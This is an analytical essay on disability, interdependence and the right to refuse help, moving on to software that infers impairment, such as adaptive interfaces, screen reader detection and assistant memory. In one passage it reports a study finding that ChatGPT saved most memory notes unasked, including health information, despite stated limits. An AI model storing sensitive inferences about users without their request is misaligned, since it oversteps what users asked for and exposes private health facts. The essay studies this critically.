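Engineers who thought only about independence would test whether she could reach the gate by herself. They would time her, count wrong turns and collisions, and record a failure whenever somebody had to step in. The friend would probably not take part in the test. *Interdependence in Action* (Vincenzi, Taylor and Stumpf, 2021) describes several systems these engineers might build. NavCog uses indoor Bluetooth beacons to locate the user and gives turn-by-turn directions. BBeep predicts where pedestrians will walk and sounds an alert to both the user and the pedestrian if they are likely to collide.

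Vincenzi and her co-authors complain that such systems treat other people mainly as obstacles. At the airport, a collision detector might sound an alarm about the friend whose arm the traveller is holding, and spoken directions might drown out what the friend is telling her. The engineers would also overlook how much the two women already do together to get through the terminal.

Vincenzi and her co-authors studied that coordination in four pairs, each with a blind or partially sighted person and a sighted guide. The pairs wore body cameras on journeys they knew well, and the researchers analysed 40 short excerpts from about four hours of recordings. In the usual technique, the guide walks half a step ahead and the blind person holds the guide's arm or elbow.

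Luke, who can tell light from dark, was chatting with his friend Alice about the weather when they came to a kerb. She raised her pitch and said, "come on step down Luke", just as his cane touched the pavement. He learned of the kerb from both her voice and his cane. He stepped down without hesitating, and the conversation went on.

Sara and her husband George had to pass through a narrow gap in a supermarket. She said "go skinny" and moved her arm behind her back. His hand followed it, which brought him behind her, and they both stopped talking. After the gap, he slid his hand back up to her upper arm, returned to her side and said "well done". Another pair, Alan and Nick, avoided oncoming pedestrians without mentioning them. Nick slowed and veered right, and Alan took the change of pace and the silence as enough of a signal.

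These recordings show how guiding works when it goes well. The pairs had known each other for at least two years and were on familiar routes. The researchers picked excerpts they found compelling, although they also looked for moments when coordination broke down. Pairs who had just met might need to talk much more.

Engineers who began from interdependence would test the two women together. They could measure how often the pair lost coordination and how quickly they regained it, whether they could carry on a conversation, and whether the blind woman could change the plan as easily as her friend. They might build a device that alerted both of them when the gate changed, or warned the blind woman of a narrow gap early enough for her to move behind her friend without being told. It could stay silent while the friend was speaking. The blind woman might use the device to take charge of the route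 while her friend looked out for suitcases.

These engineers could easily overlook the journeys she makes alone. Megan, another participant in the study, travels with a long cane and asks for a guide only in crowded or unfamiliar places. A device that worked only for pairs would be useless to her on most days. It would also fail the woman at the airport if her friend went off to buy coffee or turned out to be a bad guide. Good coordination is also harder to measure than arrival at a gate, so the engineers would have more trouble showing that one version was better than another. A good navigation aid would have to pass both sets of tests and let the traveller say whether she has company.

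### What the frame adds to asking first

The ask-before-helping norm lets a disabled person refuse help. It also requires the helper to follow her directions, but campaigns against grabbing understandably put more emphasis on asking and respecting the answer. A helper can do both and still think of the help as entirely his own work, which she may accept or decline.

The interdependence frame adds that the person being helped is a contributor who knows how the help should go. A stranger might offer to take a blind woman across a road, hear "yes, please", and then grip her arm and steer her. He has respected her right to refuse, but if he had also asked how she wanted to cross, she could have told him to let her hold his arm. She could then have felt him slow down or turn, as George felt Sara's arm move, and let go whenever she liked.

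Kameswaran, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Help and The Social Construction of Access*, used the interdependence frame to study how people with visual impairments in India find their way around indoors. They found that getting help was a skilled practice and a first choice, rather than the last resort a designer might expect. Participants routinely judged from social cues who would be willing to help, decided whether to accept an offer, and managed the helper's behaviour, which included "guiding the guide", or teaching the helper how to guide them. Caste, class, gender and disability also influenced who helped and on whose terms, so participants who knew how they should be helped were not always helped that way.

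The person keeps contributing after saying yes. Joseph had agreed to move the trolley and did not object to any of Gwen's instructions. A guide who listened only for a refusal would have had no reason to stop when Joseph asked where they were going, and the tables would have gone back out of the door.

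## Whether interdependence weakens the right to refuse help

Suppose a man takes a blind woman's arm at a kerb, and she tells him she can manage. He replies that nobody really manages alone and that there is no shame in accepting help. Both statements are true, and Mingus and Bennett have written much the same, but he is using them to overrule her.

She relies on other people, but that doesn't settle which people, for what, or when. She relies on whoever painted the crossing and on the drivers who stop at it, and neither fact gives this man a right to take her arm. It is harder to say whether the interdependence frame makes his mistake more likely. Its supporters can argue that it rules the mistake out, while some critics worry that talk of mutual reliance makes imposed dependence less visible.

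### The case that interdependence requires consent

Two people can produce access together only if each responds to the other. George got through the gap in the supermarket because Sara signalled and he moved his hand to follow her arm. If she had grabbed his wrist and pulled him, he would still have got through, but she would have done all the work. Under the interdependence frame, researchers should also count what disabled people know and do. That includes refusals, because a disabled person who refuses help is telling the helper that it is wrong or badly timed, or that they know a better way.

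Yildiz and Gerling cite two philosophical arguments that support this reading. Hegel held that depending on others doesn't take away a person's freedom and can provide the conditions for "meaningful choice". Inga Bostad and Halvor Hanisch, who write on freedom and disability rights, argue that freedom lasts only where the people dealing with each other have "fairly comparable" powers. The woman at the kerb and the man holding her arm don't have comparable powers, since he can let go whenever he likes and she may not be able to make him let go.

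This is a good account of what interdependence should be, but "joint production" describes bad help as well as good. When the stranger kept pushing Gregory's wheelchair after Gregory asked him to stop, two people, a device and a pavement together produced the movement. That description doesn't show that the stranger did anything wrong. Bennett, Brady and Branham acknowledged that interdependence can bring "both positive and negative experiences".

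### How the idea can blur consent

The ask-before-helping norm lets the disabled person decide whether to accept help. If she and her helper think of the help as joint work, the helper may start to think of that decision as joint too, and treat her "no" as only one of two opinions.

Sometimes a helper does have a say. A guide who walks half a step ahead through traffic risks being hurt himself, so he may fairly refuse to cross where the woman he is guiding wants to cross. But his refusal gives him no right to take her somewhere else. Joint work gives each person a veto over their own part, and a helper can't use that veto to justify forcing help on someone.

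Reciprocity can add to the pressure to accept help. Someone who believes that good relationships depend on giving and receiving may feel that she owes it to a helper to let him help. That would repeat, in friendlier language, the exchange of kindness for gratitude that Kavanagh describes.

"Interdependent" can also become a polite substitute for "dependent". A paper by Lewis and colleagues on home security devices, which Yildiz and Gerling quote, describes disabled people's lives as "highly interdependent with others, such as caregivers, family, support staff". The sentence would mean nearly the same with "dependent on", because it mentions nobody who relies on the disabled person. Yildiz and Gerling warn that such wording can reinforce the ranking of non-disabled people above disabled people, which those who first proposed the interdependence frame wanted to challenge.

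### Ordinary reliance and imposed dependence

Yildiz and Gerling report that some disabled people fear the word "interdependence" will hide the difference between the interdependence non-disabled people experience and the dependence others impose on disabled people. They cite Kittay's essay *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011), which explains the difference well but doesn't put the fear in those terms.

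Kittay observes that everyone depends on farmers, but most people pay a middleman for their food and never meet the farmers who grow it. A carer has to live alongside the disabled person and has direct control over the details of her life, while middlemen decide whether she gets care and what kind. Kittay calls this an intrusion that can be oppressive. Mingus's listeners didn't grow their own food either, but they could change supermarkets without asking anyone, and farmers had no control over details of their lives such as when they went to bed.

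The essay also quotes the British Council of Organisations of Disabled People, which complained that large numbers of disabled people had become passive recipients of professional interventions because of the idea that they need to be "looked after". The council added that creating dependency might be good for service providers' careers but was bad for disabled people. Someone who has lived under such services has reason to be suspicious when a provider says that everybody depends on everybody.

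### Kittay and Nishida on dependency

Kittay thinks independence is a fiction for everyone, so she does not conclude that disabled people need more of it. She thinks praising independence leaves out people like her daughter Sesha, who was 40 when the essay appeared. Sesha doesn't speak and needs help with everything she does, and no adaptation or antidiscrimination law will make her self-supporting.

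According to Yildiz and Gerling, Kittay argues in a later essay that talk of interdependence can obscure the moral and political importance of dependency itself. Sesha gives her carers joy and love but can't return their work in kind, so a theory that starts from balanced exchange has to treat her as an exception. The word "interdependence" may appeal to people partly because "dependent" can be an insult. In *Dependency*, Kittay recalls that when the American presidential candidate Mitt Romney called 47 percent of the population "dependent", many people thought the remark was offensive enough to have hurt his campaign.

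Kittay's account of care includes a check on carers who would override a refusal. She says that care needs "uptake" by the person receiving it, and that unless what carers provide is appropriate, it isn't care. By that definition, forcing a bath on a frightened woman is not care. The check matters because Kittay also objects to an emphasis on choice and asks carers to attend to needs, and an overconfident carer could use both points to justify overriding anybody. Kittay rejects paternalism too. She argues that when theorists make autonomy the norm for every relationship, they leave paternalism as the only alternative for people who fall short of it, and she recommends cooperative and attentive relationships instead.

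Kittay also worries about carers. Heumann wrote that independence is a process of the mind, but Kittay is concerned that the people who do the washing and dressing can become mere instruments of someone else's independence. It follows that carers need a right to refuse too, though Kittay doesn't say so.

*Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations* helps explain why Kittay and the independent living movement disagree. It argues that the example a writer starts from makes some aspects of dependency easier to notice than others. Kittay starts from Sesha, and Heumann from an adult who knows what she wants but needs someone else to physically do it. Each is persuasive about her own example but not about the other's.

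Nishida, a disability activist and scholar, objects to the view that interdependence is harmonious and evenly balanced. Yildiz and Gerling report her work on "messy dependency", in which emotional and practical work falls unevenly and some people have more power than others. They add that studies of care collectives, groups that organise care among themselves, have found the same. Suppose three friends take turns helping a disabled woman, two cancel, and the third arrives tired and in a hurry. She can refuse his help, but then she may not get to bed.

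Michael Fine and Caroline Glendinning, whom Yildiz and Gerling also cite, suspect that interdependence appeals to people because they are reluctant to face the harder political and economic problem of securing long-term support. Milbern similarly complained about people who romanticised neighbours' help during the wildfires.

### What accessibility researchers did with the idea

Yildiz and Gerling checked how far these debates had reached research on accessible technology. In January 2025 they searched a large index of computing research and, from 894 results, kept 70 papers that used interdependence substantially. Of these, 50 drew the concept only from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Another 17 combined that field's work with disability studies or activism, and only five cited Mingus. No clear definition of interdependence appeared in 37 of the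 70 papers.

Most of these researchers used the idea of interdependence without citing the writers who had warned about power, and many didn't define it. The figures probably understate both problems, because Yildiz and Gerling had already excluded 32 papers that mentioned interdependence only superficially.

Of the 49 papers about a specific technology, 36 dealt with technology for a single user. Twelve technologies supported two people and eight supported more, and some fell into more than one group. The number of single-user technologies conflicts less with the idea that people produce access together than it seems to, because one of the review's examples comes from Vincenzi and her co-authors, who studied blind people together with their guides.

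The way researchers used the concept matters more for consent. In 53 papers, researchers reported interdependence as a finding or used it to interpret findings, while they used it as a practical tool for design or evaluation in only six. A researcher who introduces the word after the interviews can apply it to almost any help participants described. Yildiz and Gerling also found that papers with a mainly technical and social view of interdependence often treated collaboration as good in itself, without addressing who set the terms or whose work kept it going.

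Ten papers did examine the concept's limits. Gerling and Katta Spiel considered virtual reality systems that are meant for one person but that a physically disabled person can't set up without help. They called this "potentially undesired dependency", because the helper is there only to make up for the design. Akter and colleagues raised a similar problem about blind people who run video meetings and can't choose when they rely on others.

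To repair the concept, Yildiz and Gerling propose three sets of questions for researchers:

- **Sources and definition:** Have they read the disability scholarship and activism that the idea comes from, and which definition are they using?
- **Relation to independence:** How do they relate the two ideas, and how could technology let a person move between them?
- **Effects in practice:** Who has power in the relationships they study, does the arrangement support disabled people's self-determination, and what relationships does a device lead to over time?

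The first set of questions would improve the scholarship, but a researcher could cite Mingus correctly and still build something that its users can't refuse. The third set does more to protect refusal, but none of the questions is directly about whether a disabled person can say no, or what she would lose by doing so, though researchers could easily add one that is.

### Who sets the terms

*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* comes closer to addressing this question. It analyses 90 papers published between 2011 and 2025 on the social side of assistive technology, and finds that interdependence can be both freeing and coercive. Video calls, for instance, have connected people around the world who stutter and made support groups possible, but they also favour fast, fluent speakers. Another of the papers describes an institution whose support for accessibility depended on one committed member of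 staff and could collapse if that person left.

The authors conclude that researchers had mixed up two questions. One is whether a person acts alone or with others. The other is whether she decides which to do, and on what terms, and whether other people and institutions uphold her decision. The authors call the power to make this decision and have it upheld relational sovereignty. Combining the two questions gives four situations, shown here with examples from the papers they reviewed.

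| | Others set the terms | The disabled person's terms stand |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting alone** | People who don't use their voices in social virtual reality are isolated because the platform favours speech. | People with chronic illnesses can step back and rest because policies and quiet spaces make it possible. |
| **Acting with others** | Families who need a device for a child wait months for insurers and have to meet the insurers' standard of evidence. | People who stutter design an "I'm not done" signal for video calls, which the rest of the group has to respect. |

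In this scheme, dependence means being unable to negotiate or refuse terms imposed by a carer, a building or a computer system, so even someone acting alone can be dependent. One of the reviewed studies tested smartwatches intended to help children manage their own routines. The system reduced parents' involvement even when children preferred to work with them. People therefore need to be able to refuse the withdrawal of help as well as help itself.

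The authors want designers to ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?" Much of this restates the idea of independence as control, which Oliver and Heumann had already defended. The authors usefully add that other people must recognise the decision. Gregory's clear refusal had no effect while the stranger ignored it.

The scheme is less helpful when someone can't make the decision themselves, as Kittay would point out. It also concentrates on the disabled person's authority and barely addresses conflicts between her terms and a carer's. Its evidence is narrow too. *The Three Praxes Framework* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026), a companion paper on the same 90 papers, shows that 71 of them came from two conferences. One of the researchers chose the papers for their theoretical richness, so the sample can show that interdependence sometimes coerces people but not how often.

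### Whom blind TikTok users ask for help

Lyu and Carroll (2024), in *Because Some Sighted People, They Don't Know What the Heck You're Talking*, interviewed 30 blind people in the United States, Canada and Britain about using the video app TikTok. Many of its buttons had no labels that a screen reader could read out. The researchers ranked the participants' ways of coping from most to least independent, an order that broadly matched what participants preferred:

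1. managing alone, for example by memorising where the buttons were
2. using assistive technology, especially simple physical tools such as a magnifier or keyboard
3. asking other blind users
4. asking strangers on the app, most of them sighted
5. asking carers or friends

Other blind users could teach participants to do the task themselves, so they wouldn't have to ask again. There were many strangers to ask, so participants didn't feel they were bothering the same person repeatedly. When they did ask friends or carers, they liked to choose people they had helped before.

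Strangers came ahead of friends, which may surprise anyone who has read Kavanagh. But a stranger on TikTok can't grab anyone, and refusing their help is easy. The blind user asks first, whoever is willing replies, and she can ignore a bad answer without having to face that person the next morning.

Lyu and Carroll conclude that these users saw independence as the goal and interdependence as one of several ways to reach it. This view protects the right to refuse help, because a person can turn help down when it stops serving her purpose. If interdependence were the goal, refusing help would look like a failure.

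These preferences may not be typical. Mingus, for example, wants interdependence for its own sake. The researchers could recruit only people who followed their own TikTok account, and all of them spoke English. The app may also have encouraged the preference, since videos about blind people's independent lives attract likes and followers there. Lyu and Carroll warn that this could reinforce ableism.

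### Help in India

Kameswaran and colleagues chose India for their study of indoor navigation because the existing evidence on interdependence came from richer countries. They interviewed people with visual impairments and their companions, and ran a video-diary study. They identified three kinds of interdependence: self-initiated, serendipitous and obligatory. Judging by the names, only the first kind clearly starts with the disabled person. If interdependence can be obligatory, for either the helper or the person helped, consent is not part of its definition.

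*Help Facilitates Accessibility*, Kameswaran's (2024) doctoral dissertation on the same subject, lists incorrect and unwanted help among the difficulties, along with gender dynamics and trouble finding help at all. It also includes a study of how blind passengers pay for rides booked through Uber and its Indian competitor Ola. Passengers who paid in cash had trouble telling banknotes apart and little time to do so at the end of a ride. They relied on the driver to tell them if they had handed over the wrong note and to give the right change. They didn't always trust the driver but "had little choice", and some said drivers had cheated them.

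Some passengers had sorted their notes beforehand with help from family or friends, and they didn't describe this help as reducing their independence. They could presumably choose whom to ask and when, whereas at the end of the ride only the driver was there to help.

The drivers were in a weak position too. Kameswaran explains that the companies could take between a day and a week to pass on cashless fares, so drivers who needed money that day wanted cash. Paying by phone made some blind passengers feel more independent, but passengers who preferred it sometimes had to pay in cash. Drivers' and passengers' reliance on each other didn't make the arrangement fair, and neither had caused the problem. Banknotes that people could tell apart by touch would have let passengers handle cash without the driver's help, and faster payouts from the companies would have given drivers less reason to insist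 on cash.

When disabled people do work while others help them, it can therefore be because they have no better option. A researcher who admires the cooperation could miss this.

### Which objections supporters can answer

Supporters of the interdependence frame can answer the charge that it justifies forced help by arguing that each person in joint work can stop their own part, and that a helper who carries on after a refusal is no longer working jointly. Their best examples fit this condition. Emily waited for William's "go on then" before finding the door, and Abby had an arrangement with Crissy before pushing her wheelchair.

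The fear about imposed dependence is harder to answer with a definition. One woman can turn down a guide and phone another, while a second has only one person to call. Both are interdependent with their guides, and recordings of their journeys might look the same. To tell their situations apart, a researcher would have to ask what each woman would lose by refusing help, such as a lift to work, a meal or a friendship.

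An approach based on choosing one's support won't cover a person who can't make that choice. But its supporters could borrow Kittay's idea of uptake and treat the person's pulling away as a reason to stop. That would give the person something close to a right of refusal, though it wouldn't settle what a carer should do when the person pulls away from medicine they need.

Nishida's point about unequal care and Fine and Glendinning's point about long-term support are largely about labour and money. The interdependence frame can help researchers notice that one friend is doing all the work, or that a disabled woman puts up with bad help because she has no alternative. But she still can't safely refuse that help until someone provides a second helper, or a building or device that lets her manage without a helper.

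## How AI systems infer impairment or difficulty

A device can free a disabled person from relying on a helper, but some devices also step in unasked. A phone may enlarge its buttons after several missed taps, and an AI assistant may shorten its answers because of something the user mentioned months earlier. Software infers difficulty from settings, mouse or finger movements, sound and video, the words people type, and notes from earlier conversations, whereas a stranger in the street infers it from a white cane or a hesitation at the kerb.

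Designers can use such data to guess that a user has an impairment, is having difficulty now, or wants help, and they can easily assume that one implies another. Someone with a tremor may be clicking without difficulty this morning, while someone with no impairment may be missing every link because the train is shaking. Either may want the software to leave things as they are.

### The case for adapting automatically

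The best argument for software that adapts by itself is that disabled people otherwise have to do all the adapting. In *Ability-Based Design*, Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues (2018) observe that every interactive system depends on unstated assumptions about what its users can do. The instructions on a public touchscreen at the University of Washington read "just touch the screen". To do that, a visitor has to raise an arm, extend a finger, see the target, land on it, hold steady and lift off without sliding. Someone who can't do one of these things usually has to find an extra device that makes her input look normal to the machine. In ability-based design, the designers make the system fit the user instead.

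One example is SUPPLE, a program that generated a separate screen layout for each person. The user first did short pointing, clicking, dragging and list-selection tasks. The program used the results to estimate how long that user would take with different layouts, then built the one it predicted would be fastest. In a 2008 study, people with motor impairments, which affect movement, worked 26% faster and 73% more accurately with these layouts than with the manufacturers' standard ones. The layouts closed more than 60% of the performance gap between them and people without motor impairments.

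SUPPLE adapted interfaces to people's movements without any information about their diagnoses. People with muscular dystrophy got small targets packed closely together, which suited their slow, short, deliberate movements. People with cerebral palsy, who moved fast but made more errors, got large targets spread over several tabs. A designer who knew only that both groups had motor impairments might have given everybody large buttons. This is strong evidence that automatic help need not begin with a guess about what is wrong with the user.

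SUPPLE's users knew the program was measuring them because they had to do a set of test tasks. Wobbrock and colleagues want later systems to avoid such tests and learn from everyday use. That would save people more effort, but it would also remove the point at which they agree to be measured. Ability-based design includes a principle that users can inspect, override and undo an adaptation, but the framework lists it as optional.

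Ability-based design also allows users to adjust a system themselves. But according to *AdaptType* (2026), a paper on entering text in virtual reality, much of the research has favoured automatic adaptation, and few researchers have studied systems that users configure. *Characterizing “Motor Ability” for Ability-Based Design* (2024) points out that accounts of ability-based design have never settled what "ability" is or how to measure it.

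### Pointing and typing

Software that tries to detect difficulty using a mouse can record the pointer's path, missed clicks and the time each movement takes. A run of missed clicks may come from a tremor or Parkinson's disease, but it may also come from cold hands, gloves, haste or drink, which Wobbrock and colleagues list among the things that make technology harder to use. In one of their studies, people took 18% longer to complete tasks on a phone with a fixed layout when they were walking. A layout that switched to larger text and targets when they walked removed the delay, a benefit that doesn't depend on having an impairment.

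A person's pointing ability also varies over time. Martin-Hammond, Hamidi and colleagues (2017), in *The Participatory Design of an Adaptive Interface to Support Users*, note that people with early Parkinson's may control a mouse better or worse depending on their medication and the time of day. A younger adult's control can change with sleep, excitement or caffeine. A program that kept measuring could follow these changes rather than keep treating someone as impaired because of one bad afternoon.

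Researchers showed 27 people, including five with early Parkinson's, a prototype of a program that adapts to its user. Most participants (85%) were confident that a computer could adapt accurately. Yet 78% worried about whether it would act in line with their needs, and preferred to confirm each change before it happened.

The researchers built that preference into a system called PINATA. After a period of difficulty, it displays a message that "75% of links have been too small to click" and offers to zoom in. The wording is considerate because it attributes the difficulty to the links rather than the user. The user can accept the offer, ask for more information or ignore it. Once familiar with the system, she can choose to let it zoom without asking, which is a form of standing consent.

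The records that make this possible can also reveal an illness to people who want the data for other purposes. *Who Should Have Access to my Pointing Data?* (Hamidi, Poneres and colleagues, 2018) cites research on detecting early Parkinson's from the way people use a keyboard. SUPPLE worked without a diagnosis, but an insurer with the same kind of data might be able to infer one. The paper also analyses the privacy threats and reports interviews with older adults who have pointing problems. *Exploring Older Adults' Attitudes Towards Privacy of Adaptive Assistive Technologies*, a thesis from the same project, describes eight interviews with people who have essential tremor, which makes the hands shake. The participants liked the idea of technology that collected their data to help them, but they had strong preferences about who else could see the data and why.

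In *AI-Enhanced Adaptive Assistive Technologies*, McDonald, Massey and Hamidi report a later study that asked older adults with essential tremor to sort cards showing kinds of data and the people or organisations that might receive them. Participants were most comfortable sharing data with assistive technology companies and medical professionals. They were wary of insurers and employers, and most worried about the government. They didn't mind researchers using the data, or companies using it to improve the technology for other people. The groups were small and the participants all had the same condition, but the pattern makes sense because an insurer or employer could use the information against them.

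McDonald and colleagues then put similar questions to seven graduate students in information systems, who might go on to design such software. The students were in the United States on visas and worried a good deal about the government monitoring what they wrote and clicked, but they didn't have the same worry for older disabled users. They assumed that those users' data would go to doctors, relatives and developers who wanted to help, and that giving up privacy was a fair exchange for assistance. Seven interviews are too few to generalize from, but this kind of benevolent ableism could easily end up in a product, because a designer who thinks everyone receiving the data means well has no reason to give users a way to refuse.

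### Voice and camera

Voice assistant software can measure how fast someone speaks, how long they pause and how often they repeat a sound, but it often can't identify the cause from the sound alone. A long pause may come from a stammer, a stroke or the time it takes to compose a sentence on a speech device. It may also come from speaking a second language, a poor connection or a hard question. Slurred speech may come from a neurological condition, dental anaesthetic or alcohol.

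A camera adds information about posture, movement and gaze. SwitchBack, another of the projects that Wobbrock and colleagues describe, used a phone's front camera to follow where a reader was looking. When she looked away, the program stored her place, and when she looked back, it highlighted that line. She might have looked away because of an attention disorder, a passing car or boredom, but the program didn't have to identify the reason, because the highlight would be useful in every case and easy to ignore. A system that used the same glances to label her as having an attention disorder would need much better evidence and would do more harm if it was wrong.

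### Settings and screen readers

Accessibility settings are closer to a request than the other signals are. Someone who turns on large text has chosen it without saying why, and the reason could be an eye disease, a cheap screen or lost glasses. People turn on captions because they are deaf, because they are learning the language, or because a baby is asleep. Software that goes beyond showing the captions and infers that the user is deaf may change other things the user never mentioned.

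Blind people have argued for years about screen reader detection. In a 2018 email quoted by McCathie Nevile, Léonie Watson, who uses a screen reader, explained that mobile apps could detect disability support but websites couldn't, and that the idea of letting websites do so was extremely controversial. A running screen reader is a fairly good sign that someone can't see the screen well, but the user may also be a sighted developer testing a page, someone with dyslexia who prefers to listen, or a sighted person using a blind partner's computer. Detection also misses many people. In *On Screen Reader Detection*, Roselli (2014) cites a point from the accessibility specialist Karl Groves that more people have low vision than are blind. Many people with low vision presumably magnify the screen instead.

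Detecting access technology has good uses. In the National Federation of the Blind's *Access Technology Detection as an App Permission*, Karl Belanger explains that the video-call program Zoom sends spoken alerts to screen readers when people join or leave a meeting. Developers can find the step at which screen-reader users give up on a task and fix it, and an app can warn those users that a feature doesn't work yet.

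Companies have also used screen reader detection to withhold features. When Amazon added its Alexa assistant to its mobile app, the app hid Alexa from anyone running VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, and showed an older search button instead. Users had no sign that anything was missing, and could reach Alexa only by starting the app with VoiceOver off and then turning it on. Amazon restored the feature after complaints. In May 2020 Facebook did much the same with its tool for creating avatars. Belanger understands why developers might want to spare blind users a feature that doesn't work, but thinks they should tell users about the problem and let them try the feature anyway. A blind person may well want an avatar on her profile, if only because her friends will see it.

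Marco Zehe, a blind engineer at the browser maker Mozilla, objects to screen reader detection even when developers mean to improve a page. He writes in *Why screen reader detection on the web is a bad thing* (2014) that the web is the one place where blind people can go relatively undetected, with no cane or guide dog to show that they are blind. He also expects detection to bring back the separate text-only sites of the 1990s. His example is the audiobook seller Audible, whose accessible version had fewer features and kept sending people back to the ordinary site. Watson likewise doesn't want to share personal information with the websites she visits, or to end up in what Roselli's summary of her post calls "a ghetto".

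Zehe was responding to a survey in which most screen-reader users disagreed with him. 78.4% were very or somewhat comfortable with letting a website know that they use one, and 86.5% were if it made the site more accessible. He thinks most of them didn't understand what they were agreeing to, because the question gave no context about privacy. He may be right, and by 2019 the first figure had fallen to 62.5%. But that was still a majority, and disabled respondents were more favourable than non-disabled ones. Some blind people probably understand the risk and accept it because inaccessible websites slow them down every day. Others, like Zehe, don't accept it, and a system that automatically detects everyone overrides their choice.

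Belanger proposes a permission prompt like the ones for location and microphones. Each app or website would have to ask users before detecting which assistive technology they were using, and users could withdraw permission if the result was worse. This applies the ask-before-helping norm to the detection itself. Browser makers would have to cooperate, though he admits they would gain nothing directly.

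People who refuse to disclose a disability might still reveal it, because navigating with a screen reader often leaves different traces. *Unintended Privacy Risks of Using Assistive Technology on Web Applications* describes an automated test on 3,500 news sites. A sighted reader can glance past an advertisement, but a blind reader may have to move through it to find out what it is. The test simulated those movements on 67,137 advertisements and set off 345,498 requests to tracking companies, about five for each advertisement. It shows that data about these movements leaves the page, and someone could look for the pattern later, though it doesn't show that any tracker works out who is blind.

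### Messages and stored memories

People often disclose an access need to a conversational assistant by asking for something. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a blind user who asks for a description suited to a blind person and a wheelchair user who asks for ideas for an accessible date. Such requests are usually better evidence of an access need than a missed click, because the user states the need, but they don't establish whose need it is. Someone looking for a step-free restaurant may be planning lunch with his mother, and a question about the symptoms of multiple sclerosis may come from a patient, a novelist or a worried friend. Odd spelling is also ambiguous, since it may come from dyslexia, writing in a foreign language or using a small keyboard.

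A wrong guess matters more once the assistant stores it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves short notes about a user for later conversations. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to obtain copies of their data and then donated the copies. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users.

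Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message in which the user asked for one, using words such as "remember", "save" or "forget". ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request. A search for particular words will miss some requests, such as "keep in mind that I'm deaf", so the true share of unrequested entries may be a little lower, but the search would have to miss a great many requests to lower it substantially.

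OpenAI says in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details unasked but is trained not to save sensitive information, including health information, unless the user requests it. Dash and colleagues nevertheless found health information in the stored memories of 35% of users, using an AI model, GPT-4o, to label the entries. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 100, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74%. The 35% is therefore an estimate, and it covers all health information, not only disability.

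Most of the notes were faithful to what people had written. In a further check by GPT-4o, 77% of entries repeated or summarised the user's own words and 14% followed logically from them. Another 5% had weak support and 4% had none, although some of these probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored the note "User likes Nirvana." That guess is harmless, but inferring a fact about the person from a request in the same way would wrongly record the man planning lunch with his mother as a wheelchair user.

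An accurate note in an assistant's memory can also go out of date. Someone who breaks an arm in March may ask for help with typing one-handed, and the note may still be there in June, after the cast has come off. Users can review, correct and delete these memories, which they can't do with a stranger's assumptions. But they have to know that the note exists, and checking for it adds to the work that automatic adaptation was supposed to reduce.

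Dash and colleagues propose software that warns users when a message might reveal something sensitive and suggests another wording. It would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In their tests, over 94% of the rewritten questions no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. This suits a one-off question, but a blind user who wants every picture described will have to reveal something. She can still ask for descriptions without naming an eye disease.

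EU law protects health information even when a company has inferred it. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, whose definitions Dash and colleagues used for their labels, prohibits companies from processing data about someone's health unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022, in a case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection covers data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the protection applies even if the information is incorrect. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the customer might be buying for somebody else. By the reasoning in these rulings, a stored note that wrongly describes a user as having Parkinson's is health data. It is less clear when a record of mouse movements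 that nobody has examined for signs of illness becomes health data.

### From an impairment to a wish for help

Even a fairly accurate detector can often lead to unwanted help. Suppose an app has 100,000 users, 5% of whom have a particular impairment, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 4,500 users who have the impairment and 4,750 who don't.

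| | Impaired | Not impaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 4,500 | 4,750 | 9,250 |
| **Not flagged** | 500 | 90,250 | 90,750 |
| **Total** | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 9,250 people, and only 4,500 of them (49%) have the impairment. It is right about most users, but people without the impairment outnumber those with it 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more than half of the flags. If only 1% of users had the impairment, about 15% of the people flagged would have it.

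Now suppose that 40% of the impaired people whom the detector flags want help at that moment, and that the app intervenes for everyone it flags. Only 1,800 of its 9,250 interventions, or 19%, do what the detector's designers intended, which is to reach someone who is impaired and wants help. The share of interventions that are welcome may be higher, because some of the 4,750 people without the impairment may also be glad of the help, perhaps because their hands are cold.

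A better detector would solve only part of the problem. If it made no mistakes, it would flag exactly the 5,000 impaired users, but with the same 40% wanting help, 3,000 of them would still get help they didn't want just then. Inferring that someone has an impairment is separate from inferring that she wants help, and evidence for the first is weak evidence for the second.

Supporters of ability-based design can reply that software should respond to difficulty without inferring impairment, as SUPPLE did. That avoids many of the false alarms, but having difficulty is not the same as asking for help. Felix Fussenegger retrained his handwriting because his speech software worked so badly, and he must have found writing difficult for a long time. A program that took over at every shaky stroke would have responded to a real difficulty and got in his way.

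### Letting users choose the changes

The 1,800 people in the example who are impaired and want help still need the right kind. In *Towards softerware*, Elavsky, Vindedal and colleagues (2025) tested how much this varies. They object that adaptive systems work by monitoring people's bodies, input, history and surroundings, which raises questions about privacy, trust and whether users know what the system is doing. They propose "softerware" instead, meaning software that people with disabilities can easily reshape for themselves. Wobbrock and colleagues hold up a similar model, the adjustable cockpit. The US Air Force found that none of 4,063 pilots was close to average on all ten of the body measurements that mattered most, and crashes declined only after it made cockpits adjustable.

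Elavsky and colleagues built a set of charts about energy use, made them accessible by the usual standards, and added a menu for changing settings such as text size, colours, sound and description length. Nine blind or low-vision accessibility professionals tried it, and no two chose the same settings. Two of them had night blindness. One wished everything had a dark mode, while the other found dark mode "virtually impossible" to use. A system that correctly detected night blindness in both and switched to dark mode would have helped the first but made the charts hardly usable for the second. Two totally blind participants also disagreed, one preferring short descriptions and the other wanting as much information as possible.

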